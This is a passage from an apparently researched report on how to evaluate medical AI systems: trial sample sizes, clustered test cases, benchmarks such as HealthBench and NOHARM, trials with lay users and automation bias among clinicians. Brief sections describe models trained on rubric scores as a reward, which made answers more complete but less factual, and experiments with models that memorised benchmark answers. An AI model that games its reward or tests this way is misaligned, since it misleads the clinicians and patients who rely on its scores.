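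Failing to find a difference between an AI system and a clinician does not show that the AI is non-inferior. The review of imaging studies labels one AI system "noninferior" to a radiologist with a *P* value of 0.10. If that value comes from an ordinary test for a difference, the study only failed to detect one, as small studies often do even when a difference exists. If it comes from a non-inferiority test, it does not meet the usual threshold for significance.

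Sealed Envelope's *Power (sample size) calculators* gives a standard formula for the number of patients needed in each arm of the trial. Written for a bad outcome, such as a serious complication, it is:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*ₛ(1 − *p*ₛ) + *p*ₑ(1 − *p*ₑ)] / (*d* + *p*ₛ − *p*ₑ)²

Here *p*ₛ is the event rate under standard care, *p*ₑ is the rate with the new system and *d* is the margin. The value of *z*₁ depends on the significance level, the chance of approving a system that is worse by exactly the margin. The value of *z*₂ depends on the power, the chance that the trial succeeds if the system is as good as the researchers assume.

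Suppose 2% of patients have a serious complication under either kind of care, and the margin is 0.5 percentage points. With one-sided significance of 2.5% and 90% power, *z*₁ is 1.96 and *z*₂ is 1.28, so the first term is about 10.5. The term in square brackets is 2 × 0.02 × 0.98, or 0.0392, and the squared margin is 0.005², or 0.000025. The trial therefore needs 10.5 × 0.0392 / 0.000025, or about 16,500 patients per arm and 33,000 in all.

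With a base complication rate of 2%, a margin of half a percentage point allows a quarter more complications, or 5,000 extra per million patients. Halving the margin would quadruple the trial to about 66,000 patients per arm. We can't use statistics to decide which margin is right, because that depends on how much extra harm we are willing to risk in exchange for cheaper or quicker care.

Margins can also add up. If a company shows only that each new version of its software is non-inferior to the last, four updates could in principle raise the complication rate from 2% to 4% without any trial failing. Trial statisticians call this biocreep. Comparing every version with the original standard of care prevents it.

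The trial can be smaller if the system is better than its comparator. If the system's true complication rate is 1.5% instead of 2% and the margin stays the same, the formula gives about 3,600 patients per arm. Even fewer patients are needed where current care is very poor. If 37% of patients now come to serious harm and 25% would with the system, a trial could show superiority (a margin of zero) with about 300 per arm. A hospital with poor care can therefore often get rigorous evidence from a small trial, and has less reason to settle for weak evidence than PHTI's participants suggested.

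### When one model makes the same mistake everywhere

All these calculations assume that cases are independent. This is roughly true if testers draw cases at random from everyday practice and the system doesn't change, but not if the cases come in groups of similar cases. Because copies of one model tend to repeat the same mistakes, ten hospitals that each run the same 300 cases through the same product have tested 300 cases, not 3,000.

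A different model can catch some of those mistakes. When Wu and colleagues had AI models review draft treatment plans, review by a different model raised scores 2.6 percentage points more than self-review did. The gain is small, but it suggests that the models' errors overlap only partly.

Statisticians allow for grouping with the design effect:

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of cases in each group, and *ρ* (the intraclass correlation) measures how alike the results within a group are. It is 0 when results in the same group are no more alike than any others, and 1 when they are all the same, in which case a group of *m* cases provides only as much information as one case. Each result has a correlation of *ρ* with each of the *m* − 1 others in its group, which multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, the design effect. Dividing the number of cases by the design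 effect gives the number of independent cases that would be equally informative.

The benchmark from Wu and colleagues has 1,100 items, but these are 100 cases in 11 versions each, and the researchers put *ρ* between 0.5 and 0.85. The design effect is therefore between 6 and 9.5, which makes the 1,100 items equivalent to about 120 to 180 independent ones. (The researchers allow for this in their own confidence intervals.) If a system made no severe errors on the benchmark, a better estimate of the upper bound on its severe error rate would be between 1.6% and 2.6%, rather than the 0.27% (3/1,100) obtained by treating the items as independent.

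Trials in hospitals have the same problem, because it is often easier to switch software on for a whole ward than for one patient at a time. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* is the protocol for a South Korean trial that randomises groups. Patients in the same group share staff and routines, so their outcomes are slightly correlated. Even a *ρ* of 0.01 matters when groups are large. With 100 patients in each group, the design effect is 1.99, and the trial that needed 16,500 patients per arm would need nearly 33,000.

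### Each group of patients needs its own numbers

Even a large test with no serious errors can provide very little evidence about a particular group of patients. Suppose that a system makes no serious errors in 3,000 cases, which puts its overall rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. If 5% of the patients were pregnant, the test included only 150 pregnant patients, and the system's error rate for them could be as high as 2%. To show that this rate is also below 0.1%, testers would need 3,000 pregnant patients and no serious errors among them. Finding that many by random sampling would take about 60,000 cases, so testers would do better to recruit pregnant patients specifically.

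Drug safety specialists already apply the rule of three separately to age and sex groups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. Testers need fewer cases if they assume that a system works equally well for everyone, but they are usually trying to find out whether it does.

Making claims about several groups at once further increases the number of cases needed, because each claim has its own chance of being wrong. Two sexes and four age bands make eight groups. To be 95% confident that all eight bounds hold, a tester can allow each one a 0.05/8 chance of error, which turns the rule of three into a rule of about five. Getting every group's bound below 0.1% would then take about 5,100 clean cases per group, or about 41,000 in all.

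*Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) shows how a real dataset can have too few cases to support a safety claim. The researchers wanted to show that AI policies for choosing clinical actions erred in under 1% of severe COVID-19 cases, but they had only 366 such cases. To show this for one policy, with the accompanying claims about subgroups, they would have needed at least 459 severe cases and no errors. To choose from a family of policies, they would have needed 1,233, because some policies might show no errors by chance.

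### Kinds of case that nobody sampled

Every bound so far applies only to cases like those in the test. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes a way to correct for a test with the wrong mix of cases: sort the cases into classes, estimate how often each class occurs in use, and weight the results to match. If children make up 2% of the test cases but 20% of a clinic's patients, each child's result counts ten times as much as it would in the raw average. But weighting can't correct for a class with no test cases. If a kind of case makes up 1% of consultations and is missing from the test, a system could get every one of them wrong, adding 10,000 errors per million consultations, however well it did on the cases tested.

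Testers often leave cases out for sensible reasons. Wu and colleagues started with 4,356 real requests for advice, looked for ones with enough detail and clinical importance, and added missing details to some of those they chose. Without these steps, specialists could not have rated the answers fairly. However, referrals with too little information are common, and they are where a system most needs to recognise that it cannot answer. A benchmark ten times longer, built the same way, would still not test whether it can do this.

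Random sampling from a hospital's records helps testers find rare kinds of case. By the rule of three, a random sample of 3,000 cases has a 95% chance of including at least one example of any given kind that makes up 0.1% of the total. Testers can learn from one example that the kind exists, but they need far more to measure how the system handles it. The records also cannot include next year's drugs or a new infection, and they leave out people who see no doctor, for whom the case for autonomous AI is strongest.

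## Medical exams and benchmarks

The easiest way to test a medical AI system is to give it exam questions for medical students. MedQA, one of the most widely used benchmarks, consists of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US licensing exam. Marking them takes no medical judgement, so a computer can score thousands of answers in seconds.

Scores on multiple-choice medical exam questions have risen close to the maximum. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a paper on grading medical answers for harm, reports that Med-PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, scored 86.5% on MedQA. In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (2025), Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues report that DR. INFO, a clinical assistant made by their employer, scored 95.4% on licensing exam questions. An exam that every good system passes can't help a hospital choose between them. Patients also don't supply a list of possible answers, so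 researchers have turned to open-ended questions, which are harder to grade.

### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians helped build it. It contains 5,000 invented conversations, each ending with a message from a patient or clinician that the model must answer. For each conversation, physicians wrote a rubric of criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points. An answer's score is the points it earns divided by the total positive points available.

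In one of the harder conversations, a clinician describes a patient with haemophilia, a disorder in which blood clots poorly. The patient has a large bleed into a joint. The clinician has given clotting factor, but the patient's blood pressure is still dropping and the swelling is getting worse. Ravichandran and colleagues show how DR. INFO's answer did on four criteria:

| Criterion | Points on offer | Points received |
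|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | 0 |
| Fails to tell the user to call for emergency help | −10 | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | +7 |
| Recommends clotting factor with a specific dose | +8 | 0 |

The answer earned −3 points out of a possible 25, and the scoring formula raises negative scores to zero. If the same answer had opened by telling the clinician to call the intensive care team, it would have earned 17 points, or 68%. That difference seems fair given the danger the patient is in. But the weights are a matter of opinion, and another group of doctors might not have given an exact dose more points than fluids.

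Grading one model on the whole benchmark takes more than 50,000 yes-or-no decisions, far too many for doctors, so OpenAI uses the language model GPT-4.1 instead. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that 94.1% of the cases graded by doctors had exactly two gradings. This makes the standard easier to meet than it sounds, because when the two doctors disagreed, there was no majority to show which one GPT-4.1 should have matched.

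The choice of grader also changes the score. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used three models from different companies to grade the answers of 20 models, including their own, on the 610 HealthBench conversations about mental health. The graders ranked the 20 models in nearly the same order, but Gemini 2.5 Flash gave scores about 12 percentage points higher than Claude Haiku 4.5 did. That difference is slightly larger than the gap between the best model in the study and GPT-4.1, which was well over a year old. HealthBench scores are therefore comparable only when they come from the same grader.

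### The latest scores, and what they leave out

The newest published results are for HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark based on clinicians' chats with AI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 launch page for that model, gives these scores:

| Model | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1% |
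| Claude Opus 5 | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1% |

OpenAI wrote the test, ran rival Claude models through it and graded them with its own GPT-5.4. Graders do not seem to favour their own company's models much. Flathers and colleagues found that any such preference almost disappeared once they adjusted for how strict each grader was. A bigger worry is that the same physicians shape both the test and the product. OpenAI says in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) that its network of more than 260 physicians informs how ChatGPT answers health questions, and that their feedback also becomes the criteria for its evaluations. A model trained to suit those physicians has an advantage on a test they helped to write, whether or not other doctors would prefer its answers.

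Flathers and colleagues, who work at a Boston hospital, found no clear leader on the mental health conversations. Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all scored between 61% and 63%, too close to separate. (They finished before GPT-6 Astra came out.)

A model loses points for leaving out anything the physicians hoped to see, so a score of 63% does not mean that 37% of its answers are wrong. Doctors lose points in the same way. The Decoder reports that by April 2025 OpenAI's models were outscoring answers written by physicians. OpenAI has since asked physicians to write answers with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and a separate panel rated the answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI's free model, more highly. But doctors don't normally write patients long, complete messages, so some of the models' lead may come from being better at the format.

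More seriously, an answer can contain a dangerous mistake without losing any rubric points. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took answers by OpenAI's o3 model to HealthBench questions and had a second model insert one medical error into each without changing the rest. The errors included wrong doses, missed drug interactions and invented studies. Clinical reviewers checked a sample of the altered answers and judged in 80% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

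Farrow and colleagues then graded both versions of each answer with the benchmark's rubric. The most common result was a tie. With ties counted as half a win, the original answer beat the altered one 59.9% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. On HealthBench Professional, the source of the 2026 scores above, the result was close to chance. Its rubrics have about two criteria per question, compared with 11 in the original benchmark, so fewer errors can affect the score.

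Rubrics miss these errors because the people who write them can only list the errors they expect. Physicians writing a rubric about chest pain will think to penalise an answer that tells the patient to wait, and rubrics often caught errors of that kind. But physicians are unlikely to write a criterion for every dose of every drug a model might mention. Wrong doses were among the errors rubrics caught least often, although the reviewers agreed that they mattered. Using newer models as graders (Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2) made little difference, so the problem lies mostly in the rubrics.

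An automated fact-checker can catch some of the errors that a rubric misses. Farrow and colleagues took 380 altered answers that had scored the same as their originals and had a program search for evidence on each claim. The program flagged about 78% of the inserted errors. It also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers, and nobody has checked how many of those claims were wrong.

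The study shows that a rise in HealthBench score is weak evidence that a model makes fewer mistakes like the ones inserted. Because the inserted errors were artificial, the study doesn't show how often o3 or any newer model makes such mistakes.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Licensing exams have some construct validity for doctors, since those with higher marks have slightly fewer patient deaths, but these doctors had also spent years treating patients. Tobey and colleagues describe a March 2025 paper by researchers at the University of California and the University of Virginia, who criticize developers for building medical benchmarks from exam questions without showing that the questions represent clinical work. The researchers want developers to validate benchmarks against real tasks,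 much as psychologists validate their tests.

Researchers can change exam questions to test whether a model understands them or has only learned which answer usually goes with which description. Bedi and colleagues (2025), in *JAMA Network Open*, replaced the correct option in multiple-choice medical questions with "none of the other answers". A model that understands the case can still rule out the wrong options, but the learned association no longer helps because the usual answer is gone. The language models' accuracy fell, though part of the fall may be due to the format, since people also tend to find such questions harder. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

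In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), which Tobey and colleagues summarise, Microsoft researchers tested six leading models on questions that come with a medical image. The models often chose the right answer even without the image. They also changed their answers when the wording changed trivially, and gave convincing but faulty reasoning. The six models are now at least a year old, but Wu and colleagues, who built the NOHARM benchmark, cite a 2026 paper in which models confidently described images they had not received.

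Wu and colleagues conclude from results like these that a text-only benchmark loses little, because most of what such tests assess is in the text. That may be true of the tests, but a radiology department needs to know whether a model can read a scan. If a model can answer the questions without seeing the images, a high score is no evidence that it can read a scan.

NOHARM also tests whether models react to details that shouldn't matter. For each of its 100 cases, specialists chose ten changes that should not affect the advice, such as an extra item in the patient's medical history. Every model did worse on the altered cases. These systems were tested in May and June 2026 and were much newer than Microsoft's, so the problem persists in newer models.

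### Questions the model has seen before

A model may also do well because its training data included the test questions and answers, a problem researchers call data contamination. Medical students study old exam questions too, but a model can memorize an entire published benchmark. Outsiders usually can't inspect the training data to check whether this happened.

Benchmark designers usually guard against memorisation by keeping some of the questions secret. Wu and colleagues published 30% of the cases in NOHARM and withheld the rest. To see how cheating would affect scores, they gave one model the published cases with the experts' recommendations and trained another to memorise them. Both then scored almost perfectly on the published cases but not on the secret ones. None of the commercial systems showed that pattern, which is good evidence that they had not memorised the published cases.

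Keeping test questions secret gives less protection when a developer trains a model to raise its rubric scores. Some developers now use these scores as a reward in training. Farrow and colleagues cite two such projects that improved HealthBench results, as well as research in which this kind of training made answers more complete but less factual. A model that has learned what earns high scores will also do better on secret questions, because they are graded with the same style of rubric.

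### Tests aimed at harm

HealthBench adds points for good advice and subtracts them for bad, so enough good advice can offset a dangerous recommendation. NOHARM counts dangerous recommendations separately. In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer has had a severe reaction to nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, and her doctor asks whether she can keep taking it. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised giving the next dose along with drugs to dampen the reaction.

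More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order an important test. Some of these may reflect strict grading, because Wu and colleagues' automatic grader often counted an action as missing if the answer implied it without stating it. Omissions also matter less when a competent doctor supervises the system, and may add what is missing, than when the system acts alone.

NOHARM's rubrics cover much more than HealthBench's, listing about 42 possible actions per case, including harmful ones. This should help catch the errors that Farrow and colleagues found rubrics miss, but not all of them. An answer that names the right drug with a different dose gets half credit, so a serious overdose could still earn points unless the rubric lists it as a separate harmful action.

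Triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care, shows why testers should count different errors separately. Suppose that five of every 100 people who consult a chatbot have an emergency. A chatbot that tells everyone to wait is right 95% of the time but fails every patient with an emergency. In 2026, Ramaswamy and colleagues independently tested the triage advice of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service. Farrow and colleagues cite that test as evidence that the service both underestimated and overestimated urgency. Overestimating urgency is safer for the individual patient than underestimating it, but it can fill an emergency department with people who don't need it.

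Studies disagree about whether AI products built for medicine outperform general chatbots, though many hospitals assume they are safer. These products usually search medical articles and guidelines before they answer. On NOHARM, the four that Wu and colleagues tested made fewer severe errors than the general models did. But a 2026 study by Vishwanath and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* found that general models did better. CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study* reports that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 beat two clinical products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, on MedQA and HealthBench. They also did better on 100 real questions from physicians, for which 12 clinicians rated the answers without knowing which system had written them. On those questions, the clinical products did about as well as the AI summary at the top of a Google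 search.

The studies could disagree because they used different questions and different versions of the products. Instructions also affected the results. When Wu and colleagues told systems to be complete, the general models improved and the clinical products got worse. Clinical products also scored lower when the researchers tested them by hand than through a direct software connection. Neither study settles which kind of system is safer, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. A hospital would learn more by testing the exact product it plans to buy, set up the way its doctors will use it.

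### What a hospital can use a benchmark for

Benchmarks are most useful for rejecting systems. Their cases are usually tidier than real ones, with the relevant facts already written down, so a system that gives dangerous advice on them is unlikely to do better on a busy ward. Passing is much weaker evidence, because real wards involve difficulties that the test leaves out. Testers should read the failed answers before rejecting a system. Claude Opus 5 refused to answer 10 of the 610 mental health conversations, and each refusal scored close to zero, although a hospital might well prefer a refusal to a confident mistake.

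Benchmarks are also useful for comparing versions of a product. If a vendor replaces the underlying model, a hospital can test both versions on the same questions within a day, using the same grader, and examine the cases where their results differ. It should not assume the newer version is better. Kimi K3 scored 56.8% on the mental health conversations, six points below its predecessor, and the gap was too large to be chance.

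A third use of fictional cases is to test AI systems on conditions that a hospital rarely sees. Doctors often miss spinal abscesses, for example, but one hospital may treat too few to learn how an AI system would handle them. Testers could write 200 cases in a few weeks, varying the patient's age, symptoms and description of the pain, without putting anyone at risk.

None of these uses shows how often patients will be harmed, and Wu and colleagues say this of their own figures. The rate of harm depends partly on what people do with the answers. In nearly all benchmarks, the question is already written and no user is involved who could leave out a symptom or misread the reply. Models that do well under those conditions can do much worse with real users.

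## Experiments with simulated patients, lay users and supervising clinicians

Tests involving people have so far had mixed results. AI has matched or beaten doctors in typed consultations with actors playing patients, but members of the public did no better with a chatbot than without one, and clinicians often accept AI advice they should reject.

### Consultations with actors

Medical schools test students with the objective structured clinical examination, a series of acted consultations that examiners score against a fixed checklist. Google researchers adapted it to test AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a chatbot they built to interview patients. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) compared AMIE with 20 primary care doctors on 159 scenarios from Canada, the UK and India. For each scenario, an actor had one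 typed consultation with AMIE and one with a doctor, in random order and without knowing which was which.

The actors rated each consultation on 26 scales, many from questionnaires that real patients fill in about their doctors. Panels of three specialists rated the transcripts, diagnoses and treatment plans on 32 more. AMIE did significantly better on 25 of the actors' scales and 30 of the specialists'. The specialists found no clear difference on the other two, both very important for safety, which covered whether the advice to seek further care was appropriate and whether the answers were free of made-up facts.

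AMIE's diagnoses were also more accurate than the doctors'. To find out why, the researchers had AMIE make diagnoses from transcripts of the doctors' consultations. It did about as well as it had after its own interviews, and better than the doctors who had asked the questions. AMIE was therefore about as good as the doctors at getting information from patients, and its advantage came from interpreting the answers better.

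The text-chat format favoured AMIE, because doctors rarely consult by typing and seem less thorough and less kind when typing in a hurry than they do in person. Tu and colleagues say that their study does not represent usual practice, even in telemedicine.

Liévin, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, tested a newer version of AMIE over three visits per patient, with 100 scenarios and 21 doctors. Specialists judged AMIE's overall plan appropriate after 95% of first visits, compared with 72% for the doctors. The gap was wider for treatment precision (96% against 62%), since AMIE tended to name the drug, dose and duration. But the researchers wrote the scenarios around published guidelines, and six of the 15 scales for judging the plans concerned the use of guidelines. AMIE searches hundreds of pages of guidelines before it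 answers, so it will do well on such a test. The results don't show whether its plans would suit a particular clinic.

Typed chat also leaves out everything a doctor sees and hears. Palepu (2026) announced that AMIE can now hold video consultations and that evaluators rated it favourably, but gave no figures. Another Google system, the "AI co-clinician", was tested in 120 simulated video visits with doctors playing the patients. It corrected one patient's inhaler technique and guided others through a shoulder examination, but experienced doctors were better at spotting warning signs and at physical examinations, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests*.

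### AMIE with real patients

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had AMIE interview 100 patients of a Boston clinic up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A doctor watched every chat live over a video call and could stop it if the patient was in danger or distress, if AMIE might cause harm or if the patient asked. This resembles the stage of training when a junior doctor may act only with a supervisor in the room.

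No supervisor had to stop any of the 100 chats. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a true rate of stopped chats of up to 3%. The researchers switched to a faster, smaller model after 50 patients because replies had become slow, so the result covers two systems. For each model separately, the upper bound is about 6%.

The supervisors did find smaller problems in the study, which the *Lancet* published in October 2026. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports one hallucination (a false statement presented as fact) and five cases in which supervisors clarified a clinical point. In one chat, AMIE described a patient's past operation as if it were still to come. Libnanews' *AMIE* adds that a clinician judged one case somewhat harmful because mentioning lymphoma as a possibility may have frightened the patient.

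AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 90% of patients. The final diagnosis was among the first three for 75% and at the top for 56%. These figures may slightly overstate AMIE's accuracy. The doctors could read its list before seeing the patient, and no test confirmed the final diagnosis in 52 of the 98 cases analysed, so AMIE may have influenced some of the diagnoses that the researchers used to score it.

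Specialists who did not know who had written each plan rated AMIE's plans about as safe and appropriate as the doctors', but found the doctors' plans more practical and more cost-effective. In the simulated visits, by contrast, Liévin and colleagues found that doctors did not do significantly better on anything. Real clinics have budgets, waiting lists and patients who won't return for repeat tests, which acted scenarios usually leave out. AMIE was also at a disadvantage because it had neither the patient's full records nor a physical examination.

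Real patients also do things that are not in any script. Two people booked appointments for one problem but wanted to discuss another, which was related to pregnancy in one case and mental health in the other. The study excluded both subjects, so those chats did not count. It also excluded emergencies and patients whose main language was not English, although Tu and colleagues had found in simulations that AMIE's diagnoses got worse when patients had poor English.

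The Boston study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether talking to AMIE left patients better off. Doctors read the transcript before 44 of the 98 visits and said it helped them prepare for 33 of those, according to Digital Trends' *A clinical study with Google’s special chatbot shows a strong future*. Schaekermann and Chen (2026), in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, announced a larger trial with a control group.

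### Members of the public with a chatbot

AMIE leads the conversation and a doctor sees the patient afterwards, but someone who consults an ordinary chatbot at home has to decide what to mention and then what to do. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a preregistered trial in *Nature Medicine*, tested how well people manage this. Its 1,298 participants worked through medical scenarios from a set of ten, identifying conditions that might explain the symptoms and choosing a course of action, such as seeking urgent care. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source.

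| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. A health service that offered these chatbots to the public because they scored 94.9% would have gained nothing, at least on cases like these.

The problems in the two rows need different remedies. The models nearly always identified conditions correctly when given the whole scenario, so at least 60 percentage points of accuracy were lost in the interaction between model and user. Higher scores on written cases would do little to reduce that loss, because the models' scores are already near the maximum. On the course of action, the models were wrong in 44% of cases even without a user involved, and better models could fix much of that.

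The researchers attribute the problem to the interaction between users and the model. A user may leave out an important symptom, the model may not ask about it or may bury the right answer in a list, and the user may read the right answer and choose another. Together, these failures can greatly lower the success rate even if none is common. Suppose users give enough information 70% of the time, the model then names the right condition 90% of the time, and users choose it 55% of the time. The overall success rate would be about 35%, close to what the trial found.

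Testers can find where the loss occurs by reusing the transcripts, much as Tu and colleagues did with the doctors' interviews. If a doctor who reads only what the user typed can name the condition, the user supplied enough information and the loss occurred later. If the model's replies contain the right answer but the user's final choice doesn't, the loss occurred at the last step. Developers need to know this because users who leave out information need a chatbot that asks more questions, while users who miss the right answer need shorter, plainer replies.

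Developers often replace human users with a second language model that plays the patient, which is far cheaper. The *Nature Medicine* researchers found that such simulations did not predict the failures they saw with people. One likely reason is that a simulated patient is given the whole case and answers questions fully and accurately. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* supports this explanation. Six models did almost as well in conversation with an ordinary simulated patient as on the written case, differing by at most six percentage points. When the researchers gave the simulated patients biased ways of thinking about their illness, accuracy fell markedly in all six. Researchers can therefore make simulated patients more difficult, but only in ways that somebody has already thought of.

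Trained actors have some of the same limits, which may help explain why AMIE did so well. Tu and colleagues scored the diagnoses that AMIE wrote down, whereas the *Nature Medicine* trial scored what the user believed at the end. AMIE could get full marks for diagnosis even if the patient came away with the wrong idea of what to do.

The 34.5% figure is not a reliable estimate of the success rate of today's chatbots. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were also acting out someone else's illness. A person with real chest pain knows where it hurts and has a stronger reason to read the reply carefully, though fear may make them read it less well. Google Research's *SymptomAI* describes a study of newer systems that randomly assigned 13,917 participants to one of five AI agents, so it compares the agents with one another and not with what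 people would have done without AI.

### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

Many hospitals and vendors respond to worries about an AI system's mistakes by saying that a clinician will check its output. Some experiments test whether this check works by planting errors in the output and counting how many the clinicians miss.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using and questioning AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the doctors whose advice had no inserted errors.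 After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

The control group had good AI advice, so the trial measured the effect of bad advice compared with good advice, not the effect of using AI compared with working alone. The figure is also an average over all six cases. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the drop on the other three was about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician.

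Experience only partly protects clinicians from wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct to build up the readers' confidence, and clinicians may become just as confident in a real product after it has been right for months.

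In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimating the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure made the resulting errors larger but no more frequent. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised crossover trial with pathologists, harm from adopting a wrong AI answer occurred in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so the rate was 10% of the cases in which reviewers had an AI error to resist. That is still far better than the mammography result, and it shows that clinicians can resist bad advice in some conditions.

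### How many errors a reviewer removes

A reviewer can also do harm by rejecting correct advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, published enough detail to count both effects. They had 46 physicians, nearly all of them qualified dermatologists or doctors in dermatology training, answer multiple-choice questions alone. The physicians then saw the answer and sources from CORA, an AI system that searches medical texts, and could change their minds. CORA's errors were its own, not planted. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, so they plainly gained from the help. Working back from the published counts, however, shows what their review did to CORA's answers:

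| | Physician's final answer right | Physician's final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 577 | 67 | 644 |
| CORA wrong | 31 | 61 | 92 |

CORA alone was right in 644 of 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians caught 31 of its 92 errors but changed 67 of its correct answers to wrong ones, so patients would have received more correct answers without the review.

The same arithmetic applies to any reviewer. If a system is wrong in a fraction *e* of cases, and the reviewer catches a fraction *c* of its errors and spoils a fraction *f* of its correct answers, the final error rate is:

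*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

In this study *e* was 12.5%, *c* was 34% and *f* was 10%, which gives a final error rate of 17.4%. If the same reviewers checked a weaker system that was wrong 30% of the time, with the same *c* and *f*, the final error rate would be about 27%. The review would then reduce errors slightly, but the result would still be unsafe. In practice reviewers might catch more of a weak system's errors, because they would learn to distrust it and its mistakes might be more obvious.

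Exam questions are a harsh test of reviewers because the physicians had only the text that CORA had. A doctor on a ward can also examine the patient, phone a relative or notice that the drug chart belongs to someone else. The counts also don't separate trivial errors from dangerous ones, and a reviewer may be much better at catching a tenfold overdose than a slightly wrong diagnosis. The study is good evidence against assuming that review works, but it doesn't show what share of errors reviewers at a particular hospital would catch.

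*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial that tested the diagnostic reasoning of 50 physicians. Those who had a language model scored 76% and those who did not scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. By 2026 doctors were gaining more from AI, but *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a newer trial in which doctors working with AI still did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

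In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians rejected the AI's diagnosis in 104 of the 499 cases where it differed from their own first opinion, and their final diagnosis was right in only 33 of those 104. Hospitals sometimes take the number of overrides as a sign that reviewers are paying attention, but they have to follow up each patient to learn whether the clinician was right.

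### Whether reviewers lose their skill

Review could also become less effective over time if clinicians who rely on AI get worse at the work they check. The best-known evidence is a 2025 Polish study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel that may turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that after 19 endoscopists began to use AI that highlights possible growths, their detection rate in examinations without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. However, the researchers compared two periods rather than randomising doctors to use AI or not, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

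A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it and then without it again. The six experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for the kinds of patient they saw, that final rate was no different from their starting rate.

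Neither study included enough doctors to settle the question. Three of the less experienced Norwegian doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The unadjusted results for the experienced group make a fall as large as the one in the Polish study unlikely, though the two studies counted different kinds of growth. A hospital could reasonably treat loss of skill as a real possibility and check for it by having doctors do some cases without AI. Neither study covers doctors who learn the job with AI from their first day and so never acquire the unaided skill.

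### Training, better interfaces and selective review

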